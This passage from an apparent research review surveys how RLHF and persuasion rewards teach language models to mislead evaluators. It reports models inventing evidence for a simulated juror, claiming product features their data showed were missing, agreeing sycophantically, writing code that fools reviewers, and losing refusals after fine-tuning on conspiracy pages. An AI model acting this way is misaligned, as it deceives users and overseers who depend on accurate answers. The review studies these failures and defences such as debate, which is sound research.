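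People may also have weaknesses that the surrogate lacks. So, as with Elsayed and colleagues' unhurried viewers, a failed search against the surrogate is only weak evidence that no argument would mislead people.

### Models of one person

All the surrogates so far describe people in general, or types of people. A searcher might do better with a model of one particular person. Suppose half of an audience cares mostly about cost and the other half mostly about fairness. An argument about cost convinces 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, and an argument about fairness does the reverse. Either argument alone convinces 40% of the whole audience, but a searcher who knows each reader's group can choose the argument to match and convince 60%.

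But personal information helps much less if one argument works well on both groups. If a third argument convinces 55% of each group, knowing each reader's group adds only 5 percentage points. Choosing an argument by group also works better than using the third argument only if the searcher identifies the group correctly more than 87.5% of the time.

Experiments on personalisation have produced mixed results. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes work in which Matz and colleagues matched messages to people's psychological profiles in marketing, politics and health. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that the matched messages were significantly more persuasive. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, when given information such as a person's age and education, had 81.7% higher odds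 than human debaters of increasing that person's agreement in a debate. That figure combines GPT-4's general skill with whatever the personal information added.

The largest experiments found much smaller effects from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it in three ways: telling the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included personal information, and giving that information to the surrogate that selected replies. On average, personalisation increased the change in people's opinions by 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points. Good general arguments seem to have achieved most of the persuasion that was possible.

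Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation requests in two studies. Personalised requests raised more money than general ones in only one study, and requests personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both. This fits the example of cost and fairness, in which a wrong guess about the reader's group is worse than no guess.

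Knowledge of individuals may also help a searcher choose whom to approach. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to manipulation in the games with two squares and with key presses. They report that a person's earlier behaviour predicted their susceptibility, with an absolute correlation of 0.60. About 36% of people resisted, and these people had already shown little preference between the options. A searcher with this information could concentrate on the others without changing the manipulation.

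A general model can also adapt to one person. In the game with two squares, the searcher didn't need a separate model of each player because Dezfouli and colleagues' surrogate, which was fitted to many people, updated its predictions after each of the current player's choices. The adversary used those predictions to decide what to do next.

It is still unclear what a detailed model of one person would add. In Hackenburg and colleagues' most detailed condition, the personal information was an opinion, a written reason for it and nine facts such as age and political party. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can already store memories of their users, according to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). Over months of ordinary use, those memories could include how someone responded to hundreds of arguments, which would be hard to collect in an experiment.

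## Language models trained on human approval

Companies that build chatbots already search against a surrogate for human judgement when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate highly. This usually makes the answers more useful, but it can also make wrong answers more convincing, because people sometimes rate them highly.

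### RLHF as a search

In its usual form, RLHF has three steps.

1. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person says which is better. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons.
2. The developers train a reward model to predict the comparisons. It gives each answer a score, *r*.
3. The language model answers new requests, and the reward model scores the answers. The training procedure adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeats this many times. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the original model.

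Reward models usually assume that a person prefers answer *A* to answer *B* with probability

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If *A* scores one point higher, its chance is 73%.

The training procedure is the searcher, the people who compare answers are the evaluators, and the reward model is their surrogate. In best-of-*n* sampling, the search starts again with every request. RLHF changes the model itself, so behavior that scored highly in training carries over to requests nobody has rated.

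### Correctness, human judgement and reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, how a person with limited time judges it, and the reward it receives in training. Developers want correct answers, but training increases the reward.

If the reward rises but human ratings don't, people can see that something has gone wrong. Wen and colleagues mention a model that was trained to raise an automatic score for summaries and ended up writing summaries people could barely read. The failure is harder to notice if human ratings rise with the reward while the model's answers become no more correct. Gao and colleagues' experiment left out this kind of failure.

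### Evaluators before and after training

Wen and colleagues looked for this failure on two tasks. They had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF without being told which were which.

In the reading task, Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people without a time limit had established the correct answers. Wen and colleagues trained the model once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a general reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

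In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B, another small model from 2023, wrote programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

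The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements. Each task used 250 questions.

| | Reading, specialised reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
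| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the specialised reward model, the readers' judgements were less accurate than chance. False acceptance rose by up to 24.1 percentage points in the reading task and by 18.3 in programming. Most evaluators became less accurate, so a few gullible people don't explain the change. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

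Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the original increase, and that RLHF does not make every wrong answer more convincing.

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some cited irrelevant evidence, and one switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their causal errors were subtler, and their invented evidence was more persuasive. In an argument about funding for open-access journals, the trained model added made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

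The trained programming model's incorrect programs were harder to read than the original model's, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. They also had fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's own tests but 26.8% of the supplied tests, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the supplied tests.

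The wrong outputs that evaluators accepted count as adversarial arguments, because training had rewarded the model for winning approval and people with more time could identify the errors. But readers had only three minutes for a passage that most people would need about 15 minutes to read. They used all three minutes both before and after the model's training, so many might have caught more errors with more time.

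The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Using the same questions makes the comparison fair, but these questions may be unusually hard, so the rates may not apply to all of a model's wrong answers. The increases are therefore better evidence than the rates themselves.

### Criticism of the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code. In the reading task, the model saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training. Another language model judged that 86% to 88% of these excerpts lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for agreeing with the text.

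Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

Their own results don't fully support their claim that the missing text alone caused the original failure. When they kept the new model and instructions but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the instructions must have mattered too.

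Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so they can't say whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. A model can make fewer mistakes while each mistake fools more people. Suppose the share of wrong answers that people accepted still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, while wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total. People would then accept a wrong answer about 20% of the time, compared with 24% before training, so they would be slightly better off overall.

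The programming experiment had milder problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

The LessWrong version also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the specialised reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They added that training software often cuts texts short, and that they had never asked for or explicitly rewarded deception. One reader objected that the original paper had presented its setup as ordinary practice, and had shown only that faulty RLHF might produce a misleading model.

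The experiment is good evidence that training can produce misleading arguments when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that some of these arguments also persuade hurried people who have the source in front of them. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Nobody seems to have repeated the human evaluations with the corrected setup.

### Misleading people without intending to

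A model can learn to mislead people without intending to. Suppose it supports some of its wrong answers with invented statistics, simply because it learned from text full of statistics. If raters approve of these answers more often, training will make invented statistics more common, even if nothing inside the model indicates that the raters are mistaken. The training procedure selects the misleading answers, much as a website that ranks sincerely written essays can favor the misleading ones.

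A safeguard that looks for deceptive plans might therefore find nothing. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether its output is flawed. Similar probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared. The probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. That model may have had no internal sign that its answers were wrong, or it may have had one that the probe missed.

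In other cases, the model has the information it fails to report. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a shopping assistant built on the small model Llama-3-8B. A customer wanted a particular feature, and the assistant could see a table describing three products. The researchers varied the table's entry for the cheapest one. When the table showed that this product lacked the feature, the rate at which the assistant claimed the product had it rose from 11.8% before RLHF to 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't indicate whether the product had the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

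Multiple-choice questions designed to reveal what the model treated as true suggested that it was much less confused than its claims implied. Liang and colleagues conclude that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth, not lost track of it. Training could have produced this without any plan to deceive, just by rewarding optimistic claims.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, explains that the ratings used in training came from a language model playing customers. It reports that customers' satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. The average score ended up below zero, so customers would have done better on average by buying nothing.

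The value of purchases rose when the simulated customers learned how a purchase had turned out before they rated the assistant. An immediate rating depends partly on what the customer expects from the product, and the assistant can influence that expectation but not a result the customer has already seen. In a study with real people, the assistant trained on these later ratings led to better purchases and higher satisfaction.

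### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Agreement is a proxy cue for accuracy. If users are usually right, correct answers will usually agree with them, so a rater who prefers answers that agree with the user will often choose well. This preference leads to errors when the user is wrong.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training can turn a small bias in ratings into a large change in behaviour. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If training finds the best balance between the reward and the penalty for changing the model, then

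$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

where π₀ and π are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, and *β* is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a user states something false, and the original model agrees 20% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher. If *β* is 0.1 (a value chosen only for illustration), training raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 65%. If raters choose the agreeing answer in only 45% of comparisons, the rate falls to about 3%. RLHF can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point, citing work by Shapira and Benade which found that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the bias in the comparisons.

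*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction to RLHF that chooses the model closest to what RLHF would normally produce, but only from models that are no more sycophantic than the original model. To use it, developers need a way to tell when the model is agreeing with a false statement.

Real ratings seem to favour agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes how Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users has led deployed systems to mislead people, but distinguish this from training on the ratings of people hired to judge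 answers.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent measurements with people. The researchers tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one test, they used 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

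Another test used statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the act 47% of the time, counting only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model gave such replies to only about a fifth of the statements.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then measured the effect of such answers on 2,405 people. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where forum members had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported them or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Supportive answers made people feel 25% to 62% more in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were smallest in the conversations about real conflicts.

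Participants nevertheless rated the supportive answers as better and placed more trust in the models that gave them. If developers train on such ratings, they will reward the answers that worsened people's judgement. Whether participants thought the advice came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to their views of the dispute. These experiments don't give a false acceptance rate, because a forum's verdict is not a fact and the real conflicts had no verdict.

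Raters may also know less about their own preferences than RLHF assumes. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared texts, and the experimenter secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many raters would not catch their own mistakes by looking at a choice again, though it doesn't mean that their original choices were arbitrary.

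Developers may not catch the mistakes either. Wu corrupted the comparisons used to train small reward models. The reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the comparisons were wrong, but the models' accuracy on the standard test hardly changed.

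## Language models trained to change beliefs

RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, and the misleading arguments that Wen and colleagues found were a side effect. Some researchers have instead rewarded language models directly for changing what someone believes. The model's reward increases as its audience moves towards a chosen conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is true. This is the simplest form of the searcher's problem, and it lets researchers measure how the accuracy of arguments changes as they become more persuasive.

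### Prosecutors rewarded for persuading a juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so any evidence a model cited that was not on the list was invented. In most persuasion experiments, a model can bring in any fact, which makes it hard to tell what it has made up.

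1. The prosecutor read a description of the case and the list of evidence. Its instructions were to reveal whatever most increased the chance of a conviction, but also to "be honest about what you present".
2. It wrote an argument of about 500 words. A larger language model, which could not see the list, played the juror. It replied to the argument and gave its probability of convicting.
3. After three rounds, the prosecutor received a reward based on how far that probability had risen.

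In symbols, the reward was

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f$$

where *μ*₀ is the juror's probability at the start and *μ*₃ its probability after the third round. The last term is a small bonus for setting out the answer in the right format. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the defendant was guilty or the argument honest.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them on 100 held-out trials. Against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the untrained Qwen3-4B raised the probability by 0.49 on average and the untrained Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After training, both models raised it by 0.86, out of a possible 0.90. The juror therefore finished at 96% on average, which means it finished below 50% in at most 8% of the trials. When a prosecutor can do this in nearly every case, the juror's final opinion carries almost no information about who was guilty.

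The prosecutors also became less honest. Before training, they invented about one claim per trial. After 100 training steps, they invented more than six.

To see what else had changed, Wei and colleagues used a language model to check each argument for 42 persuasive tactics. They classed 31 as legitimate, such as logical argument and appeals to shared values, and 11 as illegitimate. Invented evidence, distorted evidence and attempts to dictate the juror's belief ("I urge you to update your belief") increased most. The trained models also invented more in two tasks they had not been trained on, trying to persuade a buyer to view a house and giving a patient nutrition advice.

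The same model searched for these tactics and played the juror. When given the list of evidence, it could identify the invented claims, but as a juror without the list, it was persuaded by arguments that contained them. These arguments nearly meet the definition of an adversarial argument, which an evaluator accepts but would reject on fuller examination. They fall short because many of the defendants may have been guilty, and because nobody asked the juror for a new verdict after showing it the list.

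### Honest tactics that also worked

The models could also earn the reward without being dishonest. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 attempts by the two models to persuade the stubborn juror, written under several kinds of instructions, and measured how strongly each tactic was associated with a higher final probability of conviction. A strong case makes a conviction more likely whatever the prosecutor does, so they first removed the average differences between trials. They also removed the average differences between models and between instructions.

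Distorting evidence, telling the juror what to believe and inventing evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with persuasion. But several legitimate tactics also had positive associations, including logical argument and anchoring (giving the juror an early piece of information as a reference point). Training rewarded the prosecutor for producing belief by any means, so it could favour whichever successful tactic the model found most easily. A small model with little evidence in its case file presumably finds it easier to invent a witness than to build a good argument from the witnesses it has.

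These associations don't prove that the tactics caused the persuasion. Wei and colleagues did not adjust for the number of claims in each argument, and a prosecutor who invents evidence usually also presents more of it.

### Why a stubborn juror heard more inventions

Wei and colleagues also trained prosecutors against a neutral juror, who started at 50%. After training, Qwen3-4B used invented evidence in 73% of trials against the neutral juror and in nearly all trials against the stubborn one.

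Bayes' rule, which the juror was told to follow, may explain this. Moving a juror from 50% to 96% confidence in guilt takes evidence that is 24 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. Starting from 10%, the evidence has to be 216 times as likely. The real evidence is the same in both cases, so a prosecutor facing the juror who starts at 10% is more likely to run out of it before reaching 96%, and has more to gain from making something up.

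Being hard to persuade is therefore different from being discerning. A discerning juror would respond less to invented evidence than to real evidence, but the stubborn juror only demanded more of both, like a reader in the experiments on belief bias who accepts fewer arguments without getting better at telling valid ones from invalid ones. Neither juror could check the prosecutor's claims, though, so the result doesn't show that a sceptic with access to the file would do equally badly.

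### Whether the models knew they were inventing

When a model invents a claim, it may be lying or mistaken. To find out which, Wei and colleagues asked each model whether its own invented claims were true facts about the case. In the trial of Francis Smith, who killed Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, the model had to say whether it was true that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. Sometimes the researchers asked this outside the trial. Other times they replayed the trial up to the invented claim, and the judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer for the record.

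Training made the models more prone to invent evidence and less able to notice when they had done so. Inventions from later in training were easier to recognise, so they had apparently become more blatant. But later versions of the models were worse at recognising any given set of inventions, and all versions made more errors during a trial than outside it. Some of the false evidence was therefore probably not deliberate.

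Teaching the models to recognize invented evidence did not make them more honest. Wei and colleagues added training examples in which the model had to label evidence as real or invented. It became almost perfect at this but used about as many illegitimate tactics as before. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant similarly claimed that products had features its own table showed were missing.

### Countermeasures and their cost

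When Wei and colleagues gave the untrained models a list of permitted and forbidden tactics, the number of forbidden ones fell by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. They got larger reductions of 16.4% to 45.1% by first training the models on 614 honest arguments, written either by the models themselves or by the more capable GPT-5.4-mini. But once the reward for persuasion took effect, the models soon went back to forbidden tactics. Some listed the forbidden tactics in their reasoning and then used them anyway. The models trained on GPT-5.4-mini's arguments remained somewhat more honest than the others.

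Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic that appeared in a trial. This penalty was a third of the most a prosecutor could gain from the stubborn juror. The table compares the results with those from training on persuasion alone. Each cell gives the figure for Qwen3-4B first, then Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Forbidden tactics per trial | Rise in the juror's belief |
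|---|---|---|
| Persuasion only, 100 steps | Up by more than 25% in both | Up 76% and 132% |
| With the penalty, 200 steps | Down 56.7% and 55.3% | Up 27.3% and 26.0% |
| With the penalty, after learning from GPT-5.4-mini | Down 72.1% and 60.5% | Up 31.0% and 48.5% |

The comparison is rough because the models with the penalty were also given the list of permitted and forbidden tactics. Even so, the penalty clearly prevented much of the gain in persuasiveness. Good examples from GPT-5.4-mini restored part of that gain, perhaps because they included honest methods the models would not have found on their own.

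The penalty was better at removing attempts to pressure the juror than at removing false or distorted evidence. It counted each tactic only once per trial, so a prosecutor who had already invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without increasing the penalty. It also requires an auditor who has the full list of evidence, and no such list exists for most arguments outside a courtroom.

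The juror in all these results was a language model, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it may not respond as people do. Moore and colleagues found that simulated people could change their minds dramatically when a persuader only repeated that a claim was true. Telling the juror what to believe may work for the same reason, but a human juror might well resent it. The experiment is good evidence that a reward for persuasion can teach a small model to invent evidence when the evaluator can't check it, but it doesn't show how far the invented evidence would have persuaded people.

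### Training tested on human opinions

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured both persuasion and accuracy in conversations between people and language models. In the United Kingdom, 76,977 adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A language model picked out 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and another with access to web search scored each claim's accuracy. On a sample of messages, the second model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all the claims as accurate.

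Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making openly available models more persuasive. They trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, and they used a reward model to select each reply from at least 12 candidates. The table shows the effects of both methods, in percentage points, along with the difference between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
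|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Choosing replies lowered accuracy only slightly, but the search was also small, at less than four bits per reply. The change in GPT-4o was much larger. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions or whether the changes had anything to do with persuasion, so comparing them is a weaker test of what persuasion training does.

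Instructions could also reduce accuracy. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies Hackenburg and colleagues tried. With these instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect. In these, opinions moved by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. The number of claims rose from 5.6 to 22.1 per conversation, and the inaccurate share from 16.0% to 29.7%. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that participants read about 16 accurate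 claims instead of five, and nearly seven inaccurate ones instead of one.

Another experiment with people reached a different conclusion about which kind of training works. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) recruited 835 adult native English speakers living in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. On average, participants were 39 years old and slightly left of centre politically. Each participant read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation or add judges to the Supreme Court, and rated their opinion before and after each one.

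The texts came from a neutral source, from GPT-4, or from a small Llama model at one of three stages of training.

1. Dalmiere and colleagues first trained the model on web pages promoting conspiracy theories. The original model had refused requests to be more persuasive, and this training stopped the refusals.
2. They then trained it to imitate arguments from a collection published by Anthropic, in which people had rated their opinions before and after reading each argument.
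3. Finally, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had changed opinions more.

Training on arguments increased the average change of opinion from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale. If one person read texts from the model before that training and another read texts from the model after it, the second person would have changed more in about 58% of random comparisons. The last stage of training raised the average only slightly, to 0.185. GPT-4's texts had no more effect than the neutral ones, although they were personalised and GPT-4 was told to persuade.

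These findings seem to reverse those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who gained little from imitation and more from selecting for persuasion. Differences in method could explain this. Dalmiere and colleagues took their pairs from the same collection as the arguments the model had learned to imitate, so it may have had little left to learn from the last stage. Their participants also read fixed texts and couldn't reply. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that failing to find a benefit doesn't prove there is none, and they did not register their analysis in advance.

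Dalmiere and colleagues showed that a small model can learn to be more persuasive from a modest collection of arguments. They did not check whether the texts were accurate, so their experiment doesn't show whether this made the model less truthful. The conspiracy theories may also have mattered less than they seem to, since they were meant to make the model follow instructions.

### More persuasive than expert debaters

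The most recent measurements come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared human persuaders with commercial language models from several companies. The models had no special training in persuasion but were instructed to provide information. In text conversations about ten British policy questions, they moved opinions by about 13 to 14 points more than a chat about something unrelated to politics did. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved opinions by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching.

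When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. The remaining effect was still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect was not.

The models made about 37 factual claims per conversation. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Participants hardly noticed the difference. Their suspicion that the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

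Policy questions have no agreed correct answers, so the 2025 and 2026 experiments do not give a false acceptance rate for the conclusions. But they do suggest that participants had little ability to filter out false premises during a conversation of about 14 minutes. Participants could have challenged a figure they knew was wrong, but few people know the figures on ten areas of government policy.

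### Whether inaccuracy caused the persuasion

False claims may have made the models more persuasive, or they may have been a side effect of the methods that did. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one large Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, and persuasion fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This result alone is weak evidence, because the instruction changed only about one claim in forty, and a much larger change might have had a detectable effect on persuasion.

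A comparison across all their experimental conditions supports this. Conditions with more claims were more persuasive, but for a given number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. The 2026 results are consistent with this. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. If false claims had been useless, counting only the accurate ones should have predicted persuasion better. Hackenburg and colleagues found accurate and inaccurate claims about equally associated with persuasion.

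Inaccuracy therefore seems to have accompanied the persuasion without causing it, in the sense that false claims apparently persuaded about as well as true ones. False claims could still contribute by adding to the total number of claims. A searcher rewarded for persuasion then gains nothing by favoring true claims. It will use them while they are easy to find and use false ones when they are not, as the prosecutors did with the stubborn juror.

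People may treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, as they do with length and detail, since someone with a strong case usually has many facts to offer. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether their participants did this. Each claim might instead have added a little to the case, or a longer list might have been more likely to include the one argument that convinced a particular person.

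If persuasion depends on the number of claims, models might be able to omit false claims without losing much persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Removing the seven or so inaccurate claims from the most persuasive conversations would then reduce the effect by about two points out of 15.9. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that the relationship is causal and that the last claim in a long list adds as much persuasion as the first.

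Wei and colleagues' penalty hurt their prosecutors' performance much more than that, but it covered ten other tactics besides inventing evidence, and a trial record contains a limited number of facts. A model arguing about taxes or housing can usually find another true fact to use. It can also choose which facts to leave out, and a fact-checker who scores each claim separately would not count the omissions as inaccuracies.

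## What makes human evaluators harder to mislead

Evaluators can defend themselves in several ways besides checking facts. Each defence has to stop misleading arguments and be hard for a searcher to get round by trying more arguments.

### Time, sources, incentives and expertise

Extra time helps if an evaluator would otherwise stop before reaching the flaw. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 194 people to choose between two answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had 90 seconds with each story, far too little to read it. In pilot rounds, changing the limit to 60 or 120 seconds made almost no difference, and in the main experiment people who took longer were no more accurate.

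Giving evaluators much more time can help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions that most readers had answered incorrectly after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. They chose the questions for this pattern, so it doesn't show how often extra time helps. A searcher can also respond by making the argument longer. A language model can double an argument's length in a few seconds, and a careful reader may then need an extra hour.

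Access to sources protects against invented evidence, though a searcher can still choose which real evidence to show. In one condition, Parrish and colleagues showed people the story with short extracts that writers had picked to support each answer. People were more accurate with the extracts than with the story alone, and adding the writers' arguments didn't improve accuracy further.

Incentives for accuracy may only make people answer less often. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges could decline to answer. The scoring first rewarded answering when they were at least 60% sure, and later raised that threshold to 75%. Among judges who had read arguments for both answers, wrong answers then fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, but right answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%, because judges declined three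 times as often. When they did answer, their accuracy did not change significantly. Declining is a useful defence for people who can leave a question open, but someone searching for misleading arguments can look for ones that make people feel sure.

Expertise can matter more than time and sources combined. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk, describes science questions that specialists in the right subfield can answer, but that scientists from other fields do poorly on even after searching the web for half an hour or more. This agrees with the experiments on irrelevant neuroscience and equations, where people with relevant training were the least impressed. But no evaluator is an expert in everything, and a searcher who can try different premises will tend to find ones outside the evaluator's field.

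### Warnings and practice

People can also practise on misleading arguments, much as engineers train classifiers on adversarial examples. In Parrish and colleagues' first study, workers learned after each question whether they had been right, and their accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points between their first ten questions and their last ten. Accuracy rose about as much when workers saw no arguments, so they had probably become used to the task rather than better at resisting persuasion.

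Michael and colleagues' judges practised for much longer. Bowman, who worked on the study, says participants came in for several hours a week over several months, and that judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions. He asks whether some blind spots would survive any amount of feedback, and says there is little evidence either way.

Practice can also reduce false acceptance by making people more suspicious of all arguments. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones. After a warning, the same reader accepts 60% and 20%. The false acceptance rate has halved, but the reader still judges 70% of an equal mix correctly. In signal detection terms, the reader's threshold for accepting an argument has risen, but their ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones hasn't improved.

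Games that teach people to recognise misinformation seem to have a similar effect. In 2019, the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden reported that people rated misleading posts as less reliable after playing one such game, *Bad News*. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with these games in 2023 and found that players had also become more suspicious of true news, and were no better at telling it from false news.

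Suspicion still makes a searcher's work harder, because fewer candidates succeed. But it also makes the reader reject many true claims, and it can encourage a searcher to invent more evidence, as Wei and colleagues' stubborn juror did. Specific warnings worked better than general ones in the research on repeated statements, but someone has to know in advance what to warn about.

It is unclear whether practising on some kinds of argument helps people judge other kinds. A classifier trained against one kind of alteration often remains vulnerable to others, and a search for misleading arguments can avoid the techniques that people have learned to recognise. Bowman hopes to train judges on questions whose answers people can check, then rely on those judges for harder questions, but he calls whether the training will transfer a big open question.

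### Debate

A reader who would miss a flaw in an argument may recognise it when someone else points it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to point out flaws in each other's arguments.

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
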